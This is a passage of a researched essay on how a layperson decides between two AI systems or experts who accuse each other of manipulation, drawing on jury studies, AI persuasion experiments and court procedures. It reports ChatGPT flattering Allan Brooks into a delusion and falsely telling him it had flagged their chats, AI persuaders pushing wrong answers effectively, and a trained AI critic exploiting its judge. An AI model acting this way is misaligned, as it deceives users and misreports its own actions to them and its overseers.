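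Kovera reports a clearer exception from 2015, in which jurors became more discerning when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take them through each flaw and explain how it undermined the other expert's conclusion. The criticism in the 2008 experiment was also about methods but didn't have this effect, so a specific accusation isn't enough. The arbiter has to be able to see the fault in the evidence and follow how it affects the conclusion. If B tells the bakery owner that A "ignored the definitions section", she may learn only that the two systems disagree. It would help her more if B quoted the sentence A ignored and explained how it changes the meaning of the clause.

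General doubt can also favour one side. In a trial, a party that relies heavily on its expert has more to lose if jurors stop believing experts. The bakery owner's default is to do nothing, so if the accusations make her distrust both systems, she will probably stay in the contract, as B recommends. B could therefore gain from a quarrel that damages both systems' credibility equally. In the earlier signal detection example, equal doubt left her choice unchanged only because she had no default and had to pick the more credible claim.

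### When jurors discuss the experts

Real jurors talk to each other before they decide. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, assigned 192 students to 32 juries of six. The juries heard a recorded case about a man who blamed his colon cancer on exposure to PCBs at work. Two experts described rat studies with opposite results. Only one study had a control group and peer review, and it also dosed the rats more realistically.

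The researchers varied which side had the stronger study and gave the experts similar credentials and pay. In every version, lawyers attacked both experts over their qualifications, pay, and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, a lawyer also pointed out the specific flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

| What jurors heard | Strong expert, before discussion | Strong expert, after discussion | Weak expert, before discussion | Weak expert, after discussion |
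|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks only | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Personal attacks and the weak study's flaws | 4.52 | 5.07 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Jurors who heard only the personal attacks at first rated the weak expert slightly higher than the strong one. After discussion, they rated the strong expert 0.4 points higher. Among jurors who had also heard about the flaws, the gap was 1.55 points, and almost all of it emerged during discussion. They trusted the strong expert more and the weak one less, a distinction that participants in the 2008 experiment had failed to make.

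However, nobody made a false technical criticism of the stronger study. A lawyer could have claimed that its dosing was unrealistic too, and jurors might then have found the two studies equally doubtful. The experiment therefore shows that true, specific accusations can help a group, but it didn't test whether a group can tell them from false ones.

Jurors also rated their verdicts from 1 (certain of the verdict that matched the weak study) to 22 (certain of the verdict that matched the strong study). The average rose by about 1.2 points after discussion in both conditions. The credibility ratings are therefore better evidence than the verdicts for the researchers' conclusion that discussion helped only jurors who had heard about the flaws.

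The juries did worse as groups, with only 13 of the 32 agreeing on the verdict that matched the strong study. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly a dozen must have agreed on the opposite verdict. That split is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual ratings, which averaged about 17 after discussion, unless many jurors privately disagreed with their jury's verdict.

The jurors' discussions were more reassuring. Of their 1,642 comments about the experts, 80 percent concerned the substance of the testimony and 14 percent concerned personal matters such as credentials, pay and manner of speaking. Surprisingly, juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to these personal matters were more likely to reach the verdict that matched the strong study. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who had understood the science used such comments to win over those who hadn't.

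The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 32 juries and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect includes zero. These comments also gave jurors no good reason to prefer the strong expert, since the experts had similar credentials and pay. Groups may sometimes reach the right answer because the members who understand the question persuade the others with bad arguments, but this depends on those members being the persuasive ones. In the AI debates about unfamiliar science, discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate.

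### Attacks on hired guns

Lawyers often call the other side's expert a "hired gun", meaning someone who will say whatever the client wants. The charge is partly true even of experts who believe they are impartial. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues gave 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists the same offenders' files to assess, and led each to believe that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The researchers had assigned each expert to a side, so the difference could not have come from lawyers choosing experts likely to agree with them.

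If both experts come to favour their clients, an attack on either may be fair, but it doesn't help jurors choose between them. Some mock jurors in the PCB case noticed this, including one who dismissed the question of pay because "they both got paid for it anyways". Jurors used the experts' pay as a reason to believe or doubt them in 31 comments and rejected it as a reason in 27. They were less careful about how often the experts testified for the same side, which they used as a reason in 66 comments and rejected in only 9, although the experts hardly differed in that respect either.

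Jurors could also find a difference between the experts where the researchers had tried to remove one. One juror argued against the company's expert because a company could pay more than a single plaintiff. Equal attacks may therefore not cancel out, because arbiters may find the same charge more plausible against one side. The bakery owner might easily believe that A is telling her what she wants to hear, because she does want to hear it. B's advice to stay could come from an equally strong bias towards caution, but she may have no familiar phrase for that bias.

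These attacks probably work best when the subject is difficult. According to earlier research that Salerno and colleagues review, mock jurors who hear testimony in complex language are less likely to notice scientific flaws. They also rely more on how much the expert earns and how often the expert testifies. Both effects give a side with a weak case a reason to keep the discussion complicated and personal.

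### The case for jurors

Real juries' record looks better than these experiments might suggest. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews studies in which judges recorded the verdict they would have given in cases that a jury decided. In a classic 1966 study, judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of criminal trials and 78 percent of civil trials. They disagreed mostly when the evidence could justify either verdict. Juries also seemed to require more evidence than judges did to convict. Other studies have found that the strength of the evidence influences verdicts more than anything else does.

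Agreement with a judge does not prove that jurors are right, as Hans acknowledges. If judges and juries were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, agreement in 78 percent of cases would imply that each was right about 87 percent of the time. But judges and juries hear the same witnesses, so a persuasive expert who is wrong may mislead both. Judges may also know no more science than jurors. Only about 7 percent of federal judges in the United States majored in science or technology.

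Sometimes the experts' dispute has no clear answer. Juries have reached opposite verdicts in lawsuits over whether the weedkiller Roundup caused cancer. A judge who presided over one trial wrote that there was "credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate". Different juries could weigh such evidence carefully and still disagree, so inconsistent verdicts don't prove that jurors can't understand experts.

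Jurors' existing opinions are a more serious problem. In one study that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two pieces of research, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups found the research that supported their view more convincing, and reading both pieces made their views more extreme. Law students and judges also rated death penalty research more highly when its results matched their attitudes, so better education may not solve the problem. If the bakery owner badly wants to leave her contract, hearing both systems may make her more certain that she can.

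However, jurors don't need to understand everything an expert knows. The legal sociologist Richard Lempert described a trade secrets case in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but all but one favoured what he considered a sensible verdict, because they could decide the case fairly without understanding the evidence as a scientist would. The bakery owner may be in a similar position. If the dispute depends on whether one sentence about notice applies to both parties, she can ignore most of the two systems' claims about contract law. But she has to identify the right sentence, and the systems may give conflicting answers about that too.

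## Whom do people believe when an AI and a human disagree?

Suppose System A tells the bakery owner she can leave the contract, but her accountant says the clause binds her until the end of the term. Recent experiments don't show that people reliably side with either the AI or the human in such disagreements. But when people hear only one adviser, an AI usually sways them more than a paid human does, whether its answer is right or wrong.

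### Contradictory advice

Few experiments show the same person conflicting advice from an AI and a human. In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) asked 804 people interested in the stock market to imagine an investment decision. Participants saw two labelled recommendations side by side, one from an algorithm and one from a group of analysts. One was to buy a stock and the other to sell it.

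On a seven-point scale, participants rated their intention to follow the algorithm at 3.98 and the analysts at 3.73. Their existing attitudes made a much bigger difference. People who liked the idea of using algorithms for investment rated their intention to follow this one at 4.71, compared with 2.98 among those who didn't. Attitudes towards human experts had a similar effect on people's intention to follow the analysts.

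These ratings are a poor measure of whom people would choose. Participants who were more willing to follow one recommendation also tended to be more willing to follow the opposite one, even though they couldn't both buy and sell. The ratings therefore partly reflect a general willingness to take advice. Participants also had no money at stake, and neither recommendation was known to be right.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", an AI system playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a form of talking therapy, and a second system, presented as an AI assistant, then agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor lazier, but only if Dr. Alex had seemed human-like to them. The researchers asked about impressions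 of the doctor, so the results don't show which recommendation people would have followed.

Some people would rather not choose. In focus groups reported in *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, young people said that if a doctor and an AI disagreed, they would want a third opinion or more tests. Experiments that ask people to rate or choose between two advisers don't offer that option.

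### Why people both distrust AI and rely on it too much

Whom people believe often depends partly on whether the advice is labelled as coming from a human or an AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* summarises a growing body of research in which people preferred physicians' medical advice to an AI's. PsyPost reports an experiment with 1,502 American adults in which participants trusted a human nurse more than AI, although how intuitive the advice seemed mattered most.

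The preference for human advice can reverse when sources aren't accurately labeled. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people evaluated medical answers and could not effectively tell the AI's from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about equally trustworthy. Someone who prefers doctors in principle may therefore accept a bad answer from an AI.

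What people say about an adviser can also differ from what they do. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but accepted it just as often. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person, and the researchers truthfully told them which. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they gave.

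Expertise makes people harder to sway, though not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made a judgement, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 86 percent.

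The participants abandoned a right answer 14 percent of the time, slightly more often than they corrected a wrong one. In an earlier study that used a different task, members of the general public switched answers more readily, whether their first answer was right or wrong.

Physicians can also rely on an AI too much. In experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The physicians then saw that patients recovered equally often whatever their classification. They still gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them, even in an experiment where it did nothing for anyone. These physicians saw the AI's classification before they had any evidence, whereas the dermatologists had formed their own view first. That may explain the different results, and it suggests that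 the bakery owner could be harder for System A to mislead if she read the clause before asking.

Visible errors also affect whom people believe. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, people often expect algorithms to be perfect, so they take a single mistake as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, but they blame a human's mistake on the situation.

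In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, the share of Claude's suggestions that people followed fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. For human partners, the share fell from 60.0 to 59.1 percent. The researchers had not told quiz takers whether their partner was a human or an AI, so a label can't explain the difference.

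People can't adjust for errors they don't notice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to tell truth from lies in game-show transcripts with advice from an AI. Those who weren't told that their AI was a poor adviser did worse than they would have alone. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers disclosed how good the AI was. People can therefore trust an AI too much when they can't see its many mistakes, even if they are too suspicious of another AI that made one obvious mistake.

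### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A control group took the quiz alone.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran a similar test with investments. Participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any amount invested, one fund always paid more, whatever the market did, so the right choice didn't depend on how much risk a person was willing to take. An adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant, promoted one of the funds, chosen at random.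 The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

The table gives the share of correct choices in both experiments.

| Task and adviser | No adviser | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Quiz, paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Funds, GPT-5 mini, presented neutrally | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% |
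| Funds, GPT-5 mini, presented as the bank's | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Funds, paid human | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, the AI influenced people's answers more than the human did, whether it was right or wrong. Claude roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when it argued for that answer and roughly halved them when it argued against it. People followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice mainly because they already leaned towards the right answer, not because Claude argued better for it.

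An adviser who was right only half the time would have left people about as accurate as they were without advice, or slightly less accurate. These figures imply that when an AI and a human are right equally often, people do better with the AI if both are right more than about 60 percent of the time. Below that, people do better with the human, because the human influences them less.

In a follow-up experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than people overall, but it was more successful at promoting wrong answers. This result is less certain because the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from their first experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely across studies comparing AI and human persuaders, and that context explained much of the variation.

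The investors who received advice from the bank's chatbot knew that the bank would earn a bonus if they chose a certain fund, but not which fund. Greubel and colleagues expected this knowledge to make them more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. The disclosure was milder than an accusation, since it included no claim that the chatbot was misleading anyone, and investors couldn't tell from it which advice to distrust.

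In neither experiment did people hear an AI and a human disagree. The fund experiment allows a rough projection if each adviser would change the odds of a correct choice by the same factor in a dispute as it did alone. Investors would then choose correctly 83 percent of the time when the bank's chatbot was right and the human wrong, but only 55 percent when the human was right. In a real dispute, either adviser could point out a flaw in the other's argument, which could change these figures.

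### An advantage in volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger persuaders than quiz takers and paid participants, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Persuaders discussed British policy questions with participants by text, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

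The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Most of the debaters later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI lost its persuasive advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

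Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

This is good evidence of an advantage that has little to do with being right. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The number of claims may also correlate with something else that persuades people, such as covering more of their concerns. Since the questions were about policy, nobody could measure whether the AI left people with a more accurate view.

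Other experiments suggest different explanations for the AI's success. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for some of its advantage over people, while the effect of its longer messages was less certain. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans did. In the fund experiment, the AI tended to write longer replies, but length and other features of its language explained little of its advantage. A persuasiveness score explained more, but GPT-5 mini, the model that had given the advice, also assigned the score.

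The number of claims could be a particular problem for the bakery owner's accountant. If System A makes 37 claims about the contract and he needs five minutes to check each, checking them all will take about three hours. If he answers only the most important ones, the owner may think he has conceded the rest. But unlike the debaters, who never spoke to anyone who was also hearing the AI's case, he could tell her that the other 36 claims don't matter if one particular sentence in the contract applies to both parties.

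Researchers have begun setting up debates between humans and AI systems. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), thirteen people at the University of Liverpool debated AI models or each other on a British political topic, without knowing whether their opponent was human. People recruited online then rated how persuasive the transcripts were, but these ratings don't show who was right.

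In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), an AI system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against cases written by people. An AI judge picked the winners, so the result doesn't show whom a human judge would have believed.

### When a caller accuses the bank

No published experiment seems to have tested whom people believe when an AI and a human accuse each other of manipulation. One of the closest real cases is a common bank fraud, although it usually involves two humans, or a human and an automated warning. A caller posing as a police officer or investigator tells the victim that staff at her bank are corrupt and that she must protect her savings by moving them. The bank then warns her that the payment may be a scam. If the caller has told her to expect this, the warning seems to confirm his story, as with the pre-emptive warnings discussed earlier.

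Banks publish some evidence on whether people heed such warnings. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned payments worth A$48.5 million after a scam alert. But a bank executive quoted by Finextra said that many customers still completed their payment after a prompt.

The total value of abandoned payments doesn't show how often warnings work. A few large payments could account for much of it, and it has to be compared with the payments customers completed after a warning. Some of the abandoned payments may also have been legitimate, so the total doesn't show whether the warnings helped customers tell scams from real payments. It also doesn't separate out the victims whose caller had told them to distrust the bank.

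British figures have a similar gap. Customers made about 438,300 claims between October 2024 and March 2026 for scams in which they had sent the money themselves, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Payment firms rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, which includes considering relevant warnings (Frontier Economics, 2026). But the rejection rate doesn't show how many victims saw a warning and paid anyway, since a firm can reimburse someone who ignored one.

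A customer who pays after a fraud warning hasn't necessarily believed the caller over the bank. In a survey involving the payments company Tunic Pay, reported by The Paypers, only 33 percent of British adults said they read fraud warnings before paying. These are self-reports, but they suggest that some victims never compare the two sides.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

The best-documented case of someone using a second AI to escape the first's influence is Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about the number pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video. Over the next three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the technology the world depends on was in danger (Fortune, 2025).

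Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, but it reassured him each time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. He finally escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. An extract from the investigation on Longreads explains that Gemini could recognise the delusion because it received the whole fantastical scenario in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with him over many prompts.

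The chatbot's fifty answers to Brooks were not independent opinions, because each came from a conversation that already treated the discovery as real. Gemini's answer was more independent, but that alone doesn't explain why he believed it. By then he may have been looking for a reason to stop, or Gemini may have given him a better argument. He might have dismissed Gemini's answer if he had asked two weeks earlier.

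Fortune reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the chat records and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to the company. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes his allegation that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation. The records can show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't establish how much of the harm it caused or whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

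The documented facts about Brooks concern false reassurance rather than mutual accusation, and they don't establish that ChatGPT told him to distrust his family, his doctors or Gemini. Checking a lawsuit's claim that a chatbot gave someone such a warning requires the full conversation, including what the user had asked. Even if the warning were confirmed, the user might have ignored the people around him without it.

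One case also can't show how often a second chatbot helps. Another user might describe his discovery more plausibly, leave out the details that revealed Brooks's was false, or ask a system that agrees too readily. If the second chatbot confirmed his belief, he would have more reason to keep it, and newspapers might never report his case.

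## Which procedures help the arbiter?

Gemini could help Allan Brooks partly because it had taken no part in the three-week conversation that misled him. Courts can seek the same advantage by appointing an expert whom neither side has hired, or by letting a side hire one who doesn't know which side is paying. Other procedures change how the two sides argue, or how the arbiter listens and decides. Hardly anyone has tested these procedures on people who hear two sides accuse each other of manipulation, so the evidence comes mostly from mock trials, AI judges and theory.

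### Experts who have no side

Appointing a neutral expert is probably the most common proposal for reforming American trials, according to Froeb and colleagues. Their model predicts a bias towards extreme interpretations, which a neutral expert would avoid by giving the court the most likely interpretation directly. But this assumes that the expert finds that interpretation, and experts make mistakes whoever appoints them.

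American judges almost never appoint experts, for cultural and economic reasons, according to *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*. Mock trials have had mixed results on whether jurors would favor such experts. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a re-enacted rape trial. Some heard an expert called by one side and others heard a non-partisan expert. Jurors gave the non-partisan expert no extra weight. In a different mock trial, about a car accident, a court-appointed doctor testified alongside each side's own doctor, and jurors tended to side with the court-appointed one. The second trial is closer to the bakery owner's position, because the neutral expert had to break a tie.

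If jurors simply defer to the neutral expert, their verdicts are only as accurate as that expert. This works well if the expert is right 80 percent of the time, but poorly at 55 percent. Deference also removes a safeguard. Each side has a reason to expose the other side's expert, but jurors who have stopped listening to both sides won't notice if one of them exposes a mistake by the neutral expert.

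A blinded expert is a compromise between a neutral expert and a partisan one. A litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary chooses and pays an expert without revealing who asked. Asking experts to watch for their own bias is probably less effective. In Murrie's experiment, experts' risk scores leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. When he later asked participants about bias in their field, almost all of them saw a problem, but hardly any thought they were biased themselves, according to PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts*.

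In the blinding experiment, 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts, and the researchers randomly chose whether one of the experts was blinded (*The effect of blinded experts on jurors' verdicts*, 2012, a working paper version). Jurors found blinded experts more credible and voted more often for the side that used one, according to *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*.

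These results show that blinding makes an expert more persuasive, but not that it makes jurors more accurate. Jurors' accuracy depends on whether blinded experts are right more often. A litigant could also undermine the procedure by requesting several blinded opinions and showing the court only the most favorable one. If a blinded expert would support a weak case 20 percent of the time, a litigant who asks five independent experts has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one who supports it. The bakery owner can do the same thing unintentionally if she keeps asking a chatbot until it tells her that she can leave.

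### What neutrality means for a third AI

Blinding a chatbot is easy. The bakery owner can open a new conversation with a third system and paste in the contract and the two readings of the clause, without saying who wrote each reading or which one she hopes is right. Its answer then can't be biased by knowing the author or her preference.

An AI arbiter may share other AI systems' mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Frequent disagreement between AI judges doesn't rule out a common bias. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury evaluated 60 debates on balanced topics. The jurors were unanimous in only 38.3 percent of their decisions, yet the side opposing the motion won 71.7 percent of the debates. The researchers could not explain this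 and didn't rely on the jury's verdicts.

A third system may also be too easy to sway. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports a test that found this problem. Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes how researchers can check what an AI judge is responding to. They randomly assigned AI advocates to the sides of legal cases 24,000 times, so that a judge's preference for one advocate had to come from its arguments and not its side. The bakery owner can more simply swap the order of the two readings and ask again. If the third system changes its verdict, she has reason to distrust both verdicts, but if it doesn't, she has ruled out only one source of error, the order of the readings.

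### Cross-examination and the right of reply

The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood". *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents a model that explains when each outcome is likely.

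In the model, a plaintiff has to persuade a court that will otherwise rule for the defendant. In the paper's numerical example, each side is equally likely to be in the right. There is always one document, which points to the truth 70 percent of the time. Half the time there is also a second document, which proves who is right. Each side decides how hard to search for documents, and can hide what it finds but can't forge anything. A plaintiff who finds both documents may show a favourable first one and hide an unfavourable second one. If the defendant has also found the second document, he produces it. Otherwise he cross-examines the plaintiff to convince the court that something is missing, and in the main version of the model he does this even when he knows that nothing is missing.

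The defendant wants as many plaintiffs as possible to look dishonest, including those who have hidden nothing. He holds back only because the court knows this and will ignore his questioning if it makes too many honest people look dishonest. So he takes the questioning as far as he can while the court still gives it weight.

The example's figures imply that in 1,000 cases where the plaintiff shows one favourable document and the defendant shows nothing, about 830 plaintiffs have shown everything and 170 have hidden the second document. Cross-examination makes about 365 of the first group and 145 of the second look dishonest. The court rules against all 510, but half of them were in the right. The questioning has therefore replaced some wrong verdicts for plaintiffs with an equal number of wrong verdicts against them.

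The court is worse off because both sides now search less. The defendant can rely on cross-examination instead, and the plaintiff gains less from finding evidence because he may lose anyway. In the example, the defendant's chance of finding the evidence falls from 50 to 31 percent and the plaintiff's from 86 to 79 percent.

A right of reply, which lawyers call re-examination or redirect, changes which questions are worth asking. A skilful cross-examiner stops after a damaging answer, before the witness can explain it, but in re-examination the witness's own lawyer asks for the explanation. This removes weak grounds for suspicion, so the cross-examiner has to concentrate on stronger ones. In 1,000 similar cases, about 40 plaintiffs who have hidden nothing now fail, along with about 80 who have hidden something. Fewer than a quarter of those who fail were in the right, so failure is now useful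 evidence against a plaintiff.

The table gives the paper's results for two kinds of questioning. The second kind suggests concealment more readily than it suggests honesty.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who look dishonest | Concealing plaintiffs who look dishonest | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and reply | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
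| Second kind of questioning, no reply | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
| Second kind of questioning, with reply | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

Even with a reply, the first kind of questioning improves accuracy by less than a percentage point over no examination, and the second kind slightly reduces it. A reply lets more plaintiffs who conceal evidence escape, and the prospect of questioning still discourages the search for evidence. The court would be right 85 percent of the time if it could see all the evidence itself.

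The discouraging effect probably matters less for chatbots, which can read a whole contract in seconds. Without that effect, cross-examination alone would neither help nor harm the model's ideal arbiter, and adding a reply would help her. But a real arbiter may take a failed cross-examination too seriously, and chatbots can forge evidence as well as hide it.

Fluet and Lanzi also find that the arbiter can replace the witness's lawyer by asking the missing question herself, if she questions as well as the lawyers do. If B writes that A is hiding something, the bakery owner should ask A about the accusation before believing it. Kenton and colleagues found that in AI training, a reply to a bluffing critic kept a weak judge from being misled but didn't help a better judge.

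### Experts who question each other

Concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", is a procedure that Australian courts did much to develop. The experts meet before the hearing and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They then testify together and question each other in front of the judge. Judges use the procedure mostly in cases without a jury, so experience with it is weak evidence of how well laypeople would do.

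The bakery owner could pass drafts between A and B until they have a joint statement. They might agree that the contract runs for three years, that the termination clause mentions sixty days' notice, and that the supplier has not defaulted. They might then disagree only about whether the clause's last sentence applies to customers. She could focus on that question instead of comparing two long essays.

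The agreed points could still be wrong. If both systems have overlooked an appendix, the joint statement will leave it out, and she may be less likely to look for it once they seem to have settled everything else. Pressing the systems to agree on the disputed point as well would be riskier. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of an AI model judge debates and then required them to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Copies in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, and copies in the majority 5 percent. With only two systems there is no majority to follow, but one may still give in if the other is more insistent.

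RAND has studied a more cautious version for forensic testimony, in which experts are told what a panel of their peers concluded. It combined this feedback with blinding, so the experts would not know whether the prosecution or the defence was hiring them. The feedback lets an expert see that his view differs from his field's without requiring him to reach agreement with an opponent.

### Accusations that name a fault

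Earlier results suggest a stricter rule, under which each side may accuse the other only if it names a fault the arbiter can check and explains how that fault affects the answer. Arbiters did best in debates with verified quotations, and mock jurors became more discerning when an opposing expert explained each flaw and its consequences. The rule is an inference from these results and has not been tested.

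In the opening dispute, A wrote that B was frightening the bakery owner into staying, and B wrote that A was telling her what she wanted to hear. Under the rule, she disregards both remarks, so B has to write something like "A left out the last sentence of the clause, which rules out early notice unless the other party defaults." A can't answer by describing B's motives, but it can deny that the sentence exists, or argue that it binds only the supplier and quote the words that limit it.

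She can now look up whether the sentence is there and whom it covers. If it is there and covers both parties, B's reading is probably right. She still doesn't know whether A flatters its users or B frightens them, but she no longer needs to know that to decide about the contract.

The rule would also block some true accusations. A system can mislead her through emphasis, flattery or length without making any error she could point to, and an honest opponent facing a 200-step argument may know that it is wrong without being able to find the false step. Checkable faults can also be trivial. B could make A look careless by listing twenty misplaced commas in A's answer, even though they have no bearing on the question. An accuser should therefore also have to explain what difference the fault makes.

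The arbiter also can't count on the systems to obey the rule. Kenton and colleagues' critic kept quibbling after training even when instructed to be an honest broker. She can enforce the rule only by ignoring remarks that break it, which is hard once she has read them. A limit on length would leave less room for such remarks, but Kenton and colleagues caution that the word limits that stopped their critic from exploiting the judge also restrict the critic's ability to explain subtle errors.

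### Notes, questions and checklists

Hans recommends that courts let jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial. Part of the case for these aids is that jurors build a story of what happened as they listen. They easily absorb evidence that fits the story and may disregard evidence that doesn't. A juror who has written down conflicting evidence has a chance to see it again.

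Taking notes might also have helped arbiters in the AI debates run by Khan and colleagues, where misreading or overlooking something contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts. But notes can't include evidence the arbiter never heard. Arbiters could ask questions to draw out that evidence, though asking questions made no difference to accuracy in those debates.

The simplest aid may be to wait for another round before deciding. In the debates between people run by Michael and colleagues, judges who stopped after one round gave a quarter of the wrong verdicts, about six. In 8 percent of the wrong verdicts, the judge had just changed sides and ended the debate before the other debater could respond. Judges lost points for each extra round, which may have encouraged them to stop early. Many correct verdicts may have come just as early, so these figures don't prove that waiting would have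 helped. Still, the bakery owner loses little by letting the other system answer once more whenever she changes her mind.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a checklist for people who judge AI debates. Before choosing a side, judges would assess how well each argument is supported, whether its logic holds and how it answers the other side. Such aids have made different judges' decisions more consistent. That doesn't show the decisions are more accurate, because a wordy argument could fool every judge.

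A checklist could also keep the arbiter's opinion of a side from affecting her opinion of its answer. Hans describes an experiment in which people who read about a speeding driver blamed him more for the same accident when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. An arbiter who has just caught A flattering her may make a similar mistake about A's reading of the clause. She could guard against this by writing down which sentence each reading depends on, and whether the contract contains it, before asking which system she would trust again.

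Teaching arbiters scientific method is more ambitious. It can help them follow an argument, but it can also help them find fault with one they dislike. In a mock trial that Hans and colleagues ran with community residents, jurors who worried more about the dangers of science assessed the DNA evidence less accurately. That might be a reason to teach jurors more about science, but another study Hans cites found that people with greater scientific literacy were more biased in evaluating information about climate change.

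Who gives the lesson also matters. If the bakery owner asks A how to read a termination clause, A may teach her a method that leads to the answer A is arguing for. She would do better with a guide written by someone who has never heard of her dispute.

### What a panel adds

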